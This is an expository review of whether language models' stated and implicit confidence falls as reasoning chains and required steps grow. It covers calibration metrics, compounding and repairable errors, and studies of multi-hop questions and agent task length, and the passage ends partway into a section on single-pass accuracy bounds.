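# Do language models lower their confidence as their reasoning chains get longer?

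## Confidence, calibration and the different meanings of a longer chain

Language models often write out a long chain of reasoning before answering a hard question, and anyone who relies on the answer needs to know how likely it is to be right. Consider a person who writes a twenty-step derivation and is 97% sure of each step. If a single bad step ruins the result and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty steps are right is only about 54%. A person who is still 97% sure of the result is therefore far too confident, unless they have another reason to trust it, such as a check by a different method. The question here is whether language models become less confident as the number of steps grows, and whether their confidence falls as fast as their accuracy.

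A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. The text it writes before its final answer is its trace, or chain of thought. Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples, routinely write long traces. According to *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), these traces are also distinctive because the model tries alternatives, checks its answers and backtracks. Developers typically train such models in two phases, as described in *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). The model first imitates examples of long reasoning. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to correct final answers.

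### Stated and implicit confidence

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it. The probability or phrase it gives in reply is its stated confidence, which the literature calls "verbalized confidence". The basic prompt in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asks for an answer and a confidence figure between 0 and 100. Yoon and colleagues instead offer ten ranges, each with a verbal label, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". Some researchers have the model state its confidence in the same response as the answer, while others show the model its earlier answer in a fresh prompt and ask about that. Stated confidence works with any model, including leading closed models, whose makers generally withhold token probabilities, as Mei and colleagues note. Its weakness is that it is itself generated text, so it need not match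 the probabilities that the model computes.

Implicit confidence is confidence that researchers infer without asking for a rating. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, compare this approach to experiments on rats, which wait longer for a food reward after decisions they are more confident in.

One source is token probabilities. If the answer is a single token, its probability can serve directly: *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), on debates between models, converts the log probability of the answer token back into a percentage and records it beside the stated figure. For an answer of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, take the geometric mean,

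$$c = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n},$$

so that a long answer does not score lower merely for being long. They warn that a score of 0.8 need not mean that the answer is right 80% of the time. There is also a hybrid, which Steyvers and Peters describe: the model gives an answer, a second prompt asks whether it is true, and the confidence is the probability of the word "true" as against "false".

The probability of the whole trace is a different quantity. It is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens, so it shrinks as the trace gets longer, even if the model is equally sure of each token. A trace of 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each has a total probability of about 1 in 23,000. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, point out that this number depends on length and wording, and that many different texts can express the same conclusion. A model can therefore assign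 a tiny probability to each long trace and still be nearly certain of the answer, if almost all of the traces lead to it.

Agreement among repeated samples gets round this problem. The researcher puts the same question to the model $K$ times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many final answers match the most common one. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, write this as

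$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a],$$

where $a_i$ is the answer in sample $i$ and $\hat a$ is the majority answer. Seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. The method is expensive, since every sample needs a full trace, and with few samples it is coarse. It also cannot detect an error that all the samples share.

Finally, a model's confidence can be inferred from its behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues give models four-option questions, then repeat the questions with a fifth option to abstain. They use the models' choices to estimate an implicit threshold, the level of confidence at which a model is as likely to abstain as to answer. Stopping can also be evidence of confidence, since a model that ends its trace soon after reaching an answer acts as though more work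 would add little. This applies only when the model itself decides to stop. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026), an outside rule cuts the trace off based on the model's confidence in its intermediate answers, so the stopping point depends on the rule as well as on the model.

Stated confidence, token probability and agreement across samples can differ for the same answer. A model might state 95% confidence, assign its answer token a probability of 0.999, and reach that answer in only six of ten samples. These figures are compatible because the token probability is conditional on the trace already written. After a trace that ends with the answer 42, the token "42" is nearly certain whether or not the reasoning was sound. Agreement also reflects the chance that another trace would lead to a different answer.

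### Measuring the match between confidence and accuracy

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. If $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, perfect calibration means $P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$ for every $p$. No real model achieves this, so researchers summarise how far a model departs from it.

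The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i .$$

A negative gap means underconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) first sorts the answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, often ten ranges of equal width, and then averages the distance between confidence and accuracy over the groups, weighting each by its size:

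$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

The Brier score works answer by answer and is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2 .$$

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) looks only at order. Pair every right answer with every wrong one, and count the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

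$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\#\{(i,j): y_i = 1,\ y_j = 0,\ c_i > c_j\} + \tfrac12\,\#\{\text{ties}\}}{\#\{\text{right}\} \times \#\{\text{wrong}\}} .$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For ECE and the Brier score, lower is better.

Now take ten invented answers, in order of confidence.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 0.0004 |
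| 2 | 0.96 | right | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.94 | right | 0.0036 |
| 4 | 0.92 | right | 0.0064 |
| 5 | 0.88 | wrong | 0.7744 |
| 6 | 0.86 | wrong | 0.7396 |
| 7 | 0.84 | right | 0.0256 |
| 8 | 0.82 | wrong | 0.6724 |
| 9 | 0.76 | wrong | 0.5776 |
| 10 | 0.74 | wrong | 0.5476 |

Mean confidence is 0.87 and accuracy is 0.50, so the gap is 0.37. For ECE, the four answers above 0.9 have a mean confidence of 0.95 and are all right, a difference of 0.05. The four between 0.8 and 0.9 average 0.85 with one right, a difference of 0.60, and the last two average 0.75 with none right, a difference of 0.75. The weighted sum is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.41. ECE is larger than the gap because the top group is slightly underconfident, which offsets some of the other groups' overconfidence in the gap but adds to ECE. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness (1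 or 0), is 0.335. For AUROC, there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Answers 1 to 4 have higher confidence than all five wrong answers, and answer 7 has higher confidence than three of them, so the right answer has the higher confidence in 23 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.92.

This model ranks its answers very well but is badly overconfident. A second model that gave 50% confidence on all ten questions would have a gap of zero, an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25, all better than the first model's figures. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because its confidence carries no information about which answers are right. AUROC also stays the same under any change of scale that keeps the order. Replacing each confidence $c$ in the table with $0.5 + 3(c - 0.87)$ removes the gap and lowers the Brier score to 0.13, while AUROC stays at 0.92.

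Yoon and colleagues report several metrics because each has limitations. ECE does not measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, AUROC does not measure the absolute level of confidence, and the Brier score combines the two in one number. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. With two groups of five answers, the table's ECE would be 0.37 instead of 0.41. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a variant with the same number of answers in each group. Del and colleagues use only AUROC because, they argue, stated confidence figures are often on the wrong scale. That is reasonable for choosing which answers to trust, but AUROC cannot show whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy, because that comparison requires the level of each.

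Pooling problems of different lengths can also hide the answer. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on every problem, gets 95% of short problems and 65% of long ones right, and faces equally many of each. Its ECE over the whole set is zero, but it is overconfident by 15 points on the long problems and underconfident by 15 points on the short ones. Any test of the question has to compute the gap between confidence and accuracy separately at each length, which requires defining length.

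### Five meanings of "longer"

Required depth is the number of inferences a problem needs, each building on earlier ones. It is twenty in the opening example, regardless of what the model writes. Greater required depth creates more chances for error, so confidence should fall unless the model is good enough, or checks its work well enough, to stay accurate.

Trace length, the number of tokens in the trace, is a poor measure of the work a problem requires. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested the link on a task where they could count the work exactly. They trained a small model from scratch on the written-out operations of A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and compared the length of its traces on new mazes with the number of operations the algorithm needed. On mazes unlike those in training, trace length no longer corresponded to the number of operations.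 Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, also reject average trace length as a measure of difficulty, because redundant text inflates it. They instead use the length of the shortest opening portion of a trace from which the model can produce the right answer. This is closer to the work required, but it varies from model to model, and a lucky guess can shorten it.

Researchers who use ordinary benchmarks usually have only trace length to work with, which they can compare across problems or across several samples for the same problem. Across problems, long traces are partly a result of difficulty, so confidence may fall with length because the questions are harder, even if the number of steps itself has no effect. Across samples for the same problem, difficulty is constant, but a long trace may come from an attempt that ran into dead ends or from one that checked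 its result twice. Confidence could reasonably fall after dead ends and rise after a second check.

The two comparisons can have opposite signs. Suppose a model makes two attempts at an easy problem, one with 1,000 tokens and 90% confidence, the other with 2,000 tokens and 94%. On a hard problem, its two attempts take 8,000 tokens with 60% confidence and 9,000 tokens with 64%. Within each problem the longer trace has the higher confidence, but across all four traces, longer ones tend to have lower confidence. The same reversal can occur with accuracy. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) therefore analyses ten samples per question separately from the averages across questions. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) draws sixteen traces per question and subtracts the question's own average before computing correlations.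 *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) makes the same separation for people and models, but with only one attempt per model on each item, so the comparison within an item is between different models.

"Longer" can also mean a later position within a single trace. To measure confidence there, researchers cut the trace and make the model answer. Yoon and colleagues insert the marker that ends the thinking phase and then the word "Answer:", while Hosseini and colleagues ask for a trial answer just before each "Wait". Caldarella and colleagues cut at every line break and insert a sentence saying that the model has suddenly got the answer, wording that might itself raise confidence. Confidence may justifiably rise along a trace as the model rules out alternatives and has less work left. It may also rise merely because the model has committed to the trace. *The Cost of Reasoning*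 (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes high answer-token probabilities after a trace to this commitment rather than to less uncertainty about whether the answer is correct.

Finally, a chain may be longer because the model was given a larger thinking budget. Mei and colleagues compare low, medium and high settings of reasoning effort. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) describes a stricter budget, a cap on thinking tokens fixed before generation, and contrasts it with early exit, where a rule decides during generation when to stop. If that rule stops the model once its confidence is high, short traces will be the confident ones by construction, and we can learn little about the model from a correlation between length and confidence. A larger budget fixed in advance gives the model more room to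 find and correct mistakes on the same problem, so its confidence may rightly rise, but only by as much as its accuracy does.

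## How much confidence ought to fall with the number of steps

As problems require more reasoning steps, confidence should fall as fast as accuracy does. A simple rule of probability gives a baseline for how fast accuracy falls, but the accuracy of real models can fall faster or slower than that.

### The product rule

Let $C_i$ be the event that step $i$ is right. The chain rule of probability gives the chance that all $n$ steps are right:

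$$P(C_1,\dots,C_n)=P(C_1)\,P(C_2\mid C_1)\cdots P(C_n\mid C_1,\dots,C_{n-1}).$$

The chance that every step in a chain is right is the product of each step's chance of being right given that all the earlier ones were. If each of $n$ steps has the same chance $p$, the product is $p^n$. Fifty steps at 99% each give about 61%, and twenty steps at 95% give about 36%. The product falls to a level $s$ after $\ln s/\ln p$ steps, so it reaches 50% after 69 steps when $p$ is 99% and after 693 steps when $p$ is 99.9%.

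The derivation holds whether or not errors are independent. Independence matters only if we replace the conditional probabilities with the average accuracy of each step. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its problems and gets each step right 90% of the time on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 95%, and multiplying that over twenty steps gives $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. The actual chance that all twenty steps are right is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9^{20}$, or about 0.56. The conditional accuracy rises along the chain because a run of right steps is evidence that the problem is in the error-free half. For the same reason, multiplying a process reward model's step scores requires those scores to be conditional probabilities.

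The product $p^n$ is the chance that every step is right, but a chain with an error can still reach the right answer. If it does so with probability $g$, accuracy is $p^n + (1-p^n)g$. On a four-option question, a model that guesses at random after an error has $g = 0.25$, so with twenty steps that are each 95% likely to be right, its accuracy is 0.52.

### LeCun's argument and the replies

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, used the product rule to argue that models which write one token at a time are doomed. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. LeCun concluded that this is not fixable "without a major redesign". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct text halves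 about every 70 tokens when $e$ is 1%, and about every 700 when it is 0.1%.

Miranda accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions behind it: that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that later tokens can't correct an error. Independence is the least important of the three if $e$ is the chance of an error at a token when all earlier tokens are correct, because the product then follows from the chain rule. Independence matters if $e$ is an average over all tokens, because errors that cluster in a few texts leave more texts error-free than $(1-e)^n$ implies.

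Another reply is that most tokens hardly matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite measurements in which only 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context. They call these key tokens, and they include factual claims and logical operators. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, the chance of a correct text becomes

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

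where $e_{\text{non}}$, the error rate on the other tokens, is close to zero. This makes a large difference. At a 1% error rate on every token, a text of 1,000 tokens is almost never free of errors, but if only 50 of the tokens can go wrong the chance is 61%.

However, if key tokens are a fixed share of the text, accuracy still declines exponentially, only more slowly, because a text twice as long has twice as many of them. The decline is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens, $k$, grows more slowly than the text's length, $n$. If $k$ grows with the logarithm of $n$, accuracy falls as a power of $n$, and it levels off if $k$ stops growing. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that $k$ does grow more slowly than $n$, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

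*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, re-examined the results most often cited as evidence of steep decline and found that accuracy fell more with features of the task, such as the number of facts to combine, than with the number of tokens. This is a good reason to count required inferences rather than tokens. The decline remains, because a problem that requires more inferences has more decisions to get right, and the follow-up concedes that reliability is still hard to achieve in such cases.

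### Errors that a model can repair

LeCun's argument depends most on the assumption that errors are permanent, but that assumption is false for models that check their work and backtrack. Miranda suggests replacing it with a chain with two states, right and wrong, and some chance of recovering from an error at each step.

Suppose that a right state goes wrong with probability 0.05 per step, and that the model repairs a wrong one with probability 0.2. If $a_t$ is the chance that the state is right after $t$ steps, then

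$$a_{t+1} = 0.95\,a_t + 0.2\,(1-a_t).$$

Accuracy $a$ stops changing when right states become wrong as often as wrong states become right, so $0.05\,a = 0.2\,(1-a)$, which gives $a = 0.8$. Starting from a right state, accuracy after $t$ steps is $a_t = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.75^t$.

| Steps | Chance of no error so far | Chance that the state is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
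| 10 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

At twenty steps, more than half of the right answers come from traces that contained an error. A reasoner that multiplied the reliabilities of its steps would report 36% confidence but be right 80% of the time. In this model, confidence should be nearly the same for a ten-step problem as for a fifty-step one, so flat confidence is not in itself a sign of overconfidence.

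Accuracy settles at the repair rate divided by the sum of the repair rate and the error rate. If the error rate is 0.05, accuracy settles at 0.5 with a repair rate of 0.05, at about 0.17 with a repair rate of 0.01, and at zero with no repair.

Under the same model, a longer trace and a deeper problem can have opposite effects on accuracy. Suppose that after the twenty required steps the language model takes ten more to check its work, and that each check repairs a wrong result with probability 0.2 and spoils a right one with probability 0.01. Accuracy then rises from 80% to about 94%, so the longer trace is a reason for more confidence, even though the required depth is unchanged.

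Checks can also come after every step. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure that checks each new result, retries up to $R$ times after a rejection, and keeps the first result that passes. If the check rejects an attempt with probability at most $\rho$, and a result that passes is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$, the chance that all $N$ steps end up right is at least

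$$\bigl[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\bigr]^N.$$

Liu and colleagues give an example with 100 steps, 12 attempts per step, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.0002$, for which the bound is about 0.96. If $\alpha$ is instead 0.01, so that 1% of the results that pass the check are wrong, the bound drops to 0.36. More retries barely help, because they don't make the check more accurate. Errors still compound under this procedure, but at the check's error rate. They note that the bound is a worst case, since a later step might still repair a wrong result that passed the check.

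### How accuracy declines in practice

The cleanest test of the product rule varies the number of steps and keeps the rest of the task the same. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, did this for five models on problems of 5 to 50 steps. The three tasks were tracking a 3×3 grid through rotations and swaps, updating seven variables, and working out who is allied with whom among ten agents as new alliances and rivalries appear. For each model and task, they fitted a single per-step reliability $p$, modeling accuracy at $N$ steps as $p^N$.

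Some of the fits are close. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a fitted reliability of 0.987 on the variables, which predicts 52% accuracy at fifty steps, and the model scored 55%. On the alliances its fitted reliability was 0.863, the highest of the five models, which puts the 50% point near 4.7 steps. But its accuracy on the alliances fell faster than the fit predicts, to 35% at five steps (against a predicted 48%) and 5% at ten (against 23%). A geometric curve through the observed 35% would reach 50% at about 3.3 steps, although with only 40 trials at each depth, the 35% is uncertain by about 15 points either way.

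The grid task departs from the curve differently. Claude's accuracy fell to 7.5% by twenty steps, then stayed between 7.5% and 20% through fifty steps, where the fit predicts under 3%. A geometric curve cannot level off like that, but repaired errors or lucky guesses would produce this shape. Luck seems to explain part of it, since 14.5% of right answers across the benchmark followed a trace that had already gone wrong, and an audit of twenty such cases from the alliance task found no valid alternative reasoning. One reliability figure per task is therefore a useful but rough summary. The models are also old, and none is a reasoning model, so the 4.7-step figure is weak evidence of what current systems can do.

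Chapra and colleagues argue that the true decline must be faster than $p^N$, because one error corrupts the context and makes further errors likely. This does not follow, because they define $p$ as the reliability of a step when all earlier steps are correct. Errors after the first can reduce the chance of recovering, but they cannot change the chance that the whole chain is error-free.

That distinction helps in interpreting the experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). Models received a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words. At every turn they were given a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet by the fifteenth turn, Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested without intermediate reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

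To find out why accuracy fell over many turns, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it. Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level.

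Accuracy on later steps falls even when every earlier step was correct, so confidence in an error-free run should fall faster than a constant per-step accuracy implies. Self-conditioning does not change the chance of an error-free run, but a model that has made one mistake should be less confident in everything after it. Models that think before answering did not show self-conditioning, and they managed far longer tasks in a single turn, with GPT-5 executing over 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

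Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, also found that reliability falls with depth, on puzzles that require a sequence of moves to turn one arrangement into another. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that need ten moves, 34% of those that need thirty, and fewer than 10% of those that need more than fifty. With the ten-move error rate held constant, it would have solved about 47% of the thirty-move puzzles. The paper models the error rate at depth $d$ as $\epsilon_0 + cd$, with $c$ about 0.001 per step for GPT-4o. Adding up these rates puts a $d^2$ term in the exponent, so accuracy falls faster than geometrically, though only modestly so over the depths measured. Across twelve models, accuracy was 17% to 42% with written reasoning alone and 76% to 94% with tools, so how far confidence should fall depends on the tools available as well as on the problem.

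Gan, Liao and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*, argue on theoretical grounds for a much steeper decline, in which each step's own reliability falls exponentially with its position in the chain. They chose this form partly for convenience. It implies that once reliability starts to fall, it drops by 63% at every further step, a pattern none of the measured curves shows.

Agents, which act through tools instead of only writing text, can become abruptly less successful as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HORIZON that measures a task's length by the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones under a price limit has a length of eight, regardless of how many actions a particular agent takes. They lengthened tasks in four domains by adding subtasks and collected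 more than 3,100 attempts by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. Success held steady or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply, very early for web tasks and later for operating-system and database tasks.

The drop may be sharp partly because the horizontal axis counts subtasks, which each add a varying number of actions. But Wang and colleagues also found that planning errors and forgotten constraints become the dominant failures in longer tasks. An agent that extrapolated from its record on short tasks would then be badly overconfident on tasks just past the drop.

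### The dispute over constant failure rates

The same question arises for tasks that people would take minutes or hours to complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran agents on 170 tasks and related their success to the time a human needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time. Success then halves with every additional $T_{50}$, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time:

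$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. An agent reaches 80% success only on tasks about 0.32 times as long as $T_{50}$. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks and a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

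In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, $S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$, in which $k = 1$ gives a constant failure rate and a lower $k$ means the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found $k$ of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. At $k = 0.6$, an agent succeeds on about 20% of tasks four times as long as $T_{50}$, compared with 6% under a constant failure rate, but on only 84% of tasks a tenth as long as $T_{50}$, compared with 93%.

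A curve of this kind can fall even if agents do not become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of the tasks carry a 1% chance of failure per minute and half carry 10%, and neither rate changes. The average failure rate is 5.5% in the first minute. After thirty minutes, nearly all of the surviving attempts are at easy tasks, and the average has fallen to about 1.5%. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of the form METR uses can never rule out a rising failure rate within each task, and that curves as shallow as most of METR's cannot rule out a constant one either.

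Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information. If long tasks have low success mainly because some of them are very hard for the agent, its attempts at any one task will tend to have the same outcome. Zhao compared the chance that two attempts both succeed with the chance that one does, and found no evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases, the comparison suggested a rising rate. This conclusion assumes, among other things, that a long task behaves like a shorter one continued. In the newer release, the evidence for a rise disappears when the analysis includes only tasks whose length METR measured by timing people.

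If a calibrated agent knows only how long a task is, its confidence should follow the pooled curve, whatever causes the curve's shape. An agent that can also tell easy tasks from hard ones should be more confident on the easy ones at every length. Within any single kind of task, its confidence may need to fall more steeply with length than the pooled curve does.

### What a calibrated reasoner does

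All of these results compare one problem with another. Within a single trace, an ideally calibrated reasoner's confidence need not fall from step to step.

Fix one possible answer $a$, say 42. Let $I_t$ be everything the reasoner knows after $t$ steps, and let $q_t(a)$ be its probability that $a$ is right. The next step will produce some result $x$ that the reasoner cannot yet predict. By the law of total probability,

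$$q_t(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid I_t)\,P(a \text{ is right} \mid I_t, x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[q_{t+1}(a) \mid I_t\bigr].$$

The current probability equals the average of the probabilities that might follow it, so on average the next step neither raises nor lowers it (mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale). A reasoner that expects to be less confident in the answer 42 after the next step should therefore be less confident in it now.

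For example, suppose the reasoner gives 42 a probability of 0.6 and four other answers 0.1 each. It is about to run a check on 42 that passes with probability 0.9 if 42 is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. The check passes with probability 0.66, in which case the probability of 42 rises to 0.82. If the check fails, the probability of 42 falls to 0.18. The average of these two values, weighted by the chances of passing and failing, is 0.6, the same as before the check.

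Now consider the reasoner's current best answer, which can change along the way. Its confidence in that answer is $M_t = \max_a q_t(a)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{t+1} \mid I_t] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[q_{t+1}(a) \mid I_t\bigr] = M_t ,$$

because the reasoner can always keep its old answer and gains whenever the new information favours a different one. In the example, a failed check leaves each of the other four answers at 0.21, so the reasoner switches to one of them. Its confidence in its best answer is then either 0.82 or 0.21, and the average is 0.61, slightly above the original 0.6. Confidence in the best answer should therefore hold or rise on average within a trace, even though in any one trace it may fall sharply, as it should when a check fails.

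A reasoner should account for compounding errors when it forecasts whether its final answer will be right. On average, this forecast should stay the same as the reasoner works, and at the end it equals the reasoner's confidence in the chosen answer. The forecast before starting should therefore equal the average confidence at the end, and both should equal accuracy. If each step is 95% reliable and there are no repairs or lucky guesses, that is 0.77 for a five-step problem and 0.36 for a twenty-step one. The reasoner's forecasts for the two problems should differ by this much before it writes anything. Its confidence in its current best answer, by contrast, can start near zero on each problem, when almost any answer is possible, and rise to an average of 0.77 or 0.36.

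A reasoner that cannot detect its own errors should still have less confidence in each successive partial result, believing the first with probability 0.95, the second with 0.90 and the tenth with 0.60. This does not contradict the derivation, which concerns one fixed claim, because each partial result is a new claim that depends on more steps.

The argument describes an ideal reasoner, and real models can fall short of it. It assumes that the reasoner's probabilities are coherent even about the results of its own calculations. This is a stretch, since a perfectly coherent reasoner in the standard theory would already know every mathematical answer. The argument also averages over what the reasoner expects its next steps to produce, so if the reasoner underestimates how often its checks will fail, its confidence will tend to fall in practice. Finally, the argument assumes that the reasoner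 keeps everything it has learned, but some agents in HORIZON forgot their constraints.

Even an ideal reasoner can appear to break the rule if researchers average confidence over different traces at different steps. Traces on easy problems tend to end early, so later averages cover mostly hard problems and can fall even while confidence rises in every individual trace. Rising confidence does not prove that a model is calibrated, since an overconfident model's confidence may rise too.

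## Confidence on problems that require more steps

The most direct way to test whether confidence tracks accuracy is to vary the number of steps a problem requires, or its depth, and record both measures at each depth. Very few studies have done this. Only one of those below reports mean confidence and accuracy at every depth, for a commercial model that answers without writing any reasoning. The others measure accuracy alone, the probability a model gives to the correct answer, or the point at which it stops searching for evidence. None asks reasoning models to state their confidence on problems of known depth, and the leading models of late 2026 appear only in a comparison of accuracy.

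Terminology can make it look as if there is more evidence than there is. For example, Mei and colleagues use "reasoning depth" to mean a model's effort setting, not the number of steps a problem requires.

### How multi-hop questions go wrong

To answer a multi-hop question, a model has to find several facts in sequence, using each one to look up the next. An example is "What is the capital of the country where the author of *Things Fall Apart* was born?" The first hop leads to the novelist Chinua Achebe, the second to Nigeria and the third to Abuja. Achebe and Nigeria are linking entities, which the question doesn't name but the model has to identify to reach the answer.

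A model can fail because it lacks a fact, such as Achebe's birthplace, and has to guess the country. It can also pick the wrong linking entity. The novel takes its title from a poem by W. B. Yeats, and a model that mistakes Yeats for the author will go on to Ireland and then Dublin without making another error. A model can also reach the right answer by a shortcut. The novel is set in Nigeria, so a model that associates the title with that country can answer "Abuja" without establishing where the author was born.

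Wrong linking entities are a particular problem for confidence because every step after the mistake can look sound. *HyperProve* (2026) describes a system for answering multi-hop questions and gives a real example with four hops. The correct chain ran from California to Samuel Brannan, Sacramento and Rio Linda. The system got California right but then accepted Francis J. Banfield as the person, which led it to New York City and New Jersey. The evidence it retrieved at the last hop fitted New York City well, so a system that judged its answer by how well the latest evidence fitted the latest step would not have lowered its confidence.

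In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) measured how often different failures occur. They gave eleven models chemistry questions with one to four hops and let each model search a collection of documents up to five times. After each search, the model either wrote a new query or gave its final answer. The dataset lists the facts behind each question, so the researchers could check which of them the searches had found. They limited this analysis to questions the model had got wrong without any documents.

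Models answered 77.9% of questions correctly when their searches had found something on every hop, but only 49.2% when at least one hop was missing. In 87.3% of wrong answers, the correct answer was somewhere in the retrieved text, but the model named a different entity, described the answer too vaguely or merged several entities into one. The figure was still 58.6% when the researchers counted only runs that had found every hop. Full confidence is therefore not justified even when a model has retrieved all the evidence.

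Models also dropped linking entities between searches. GPT-4o's second query left out the key entity from its previous partial answer 47.2% of the time. Astaraki and colleagues interpret this as a useful change of direction, since the rate falls in later searches. That may often be true, but if the dropped entity was correct, the model has lost the link it needed for the next step.

The 49.2% accuracy with a missing hop also suggests that shortcuts are common. In nearly half of these runs, the model answered correctly although its searches had apparently never found a fact that the question was supposed to require. It may have remembered the fact, guessed it, or reached the answer without it. A question's hop count in a dataset can therefore be higher than the number of inferences a model makes, and a model that takes a shortcut may be right to be more confident than the hop count implies.

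Accuracy still falls with hop count, even for recent models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories on questions about a collection of documents. In the easier condition, all six answered every two-hop question correctly, but the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 92.6% at three hops, 76.5% at four and 66.7% at five. To stay calibrated, the model would need an average confidence 33 percentage points lower on five-hop questions than on two-hop ones. The five-hop figure comes from only 21 attempts, so it could easily be off by 20 points, and some of the other models did slightly better at five hops than at four. The hop counts also come from the design of the document collection, so models may be able to answer some questions in fewer steps.

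### A ceiling on accuracy in a single pass

In *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect accuracy to fall suddenly once a multi-hop question becomes too complex. They consider a model that gets a question and a set of passages and must produce its reasoning and answer in a single response. They compare the information demand $\beta$, which is the uncertainty about the answer given the question and passages, with the output capacity $C$, which is the entropy of the model's output and limits how much information the output can carry. Both are measured in bits.

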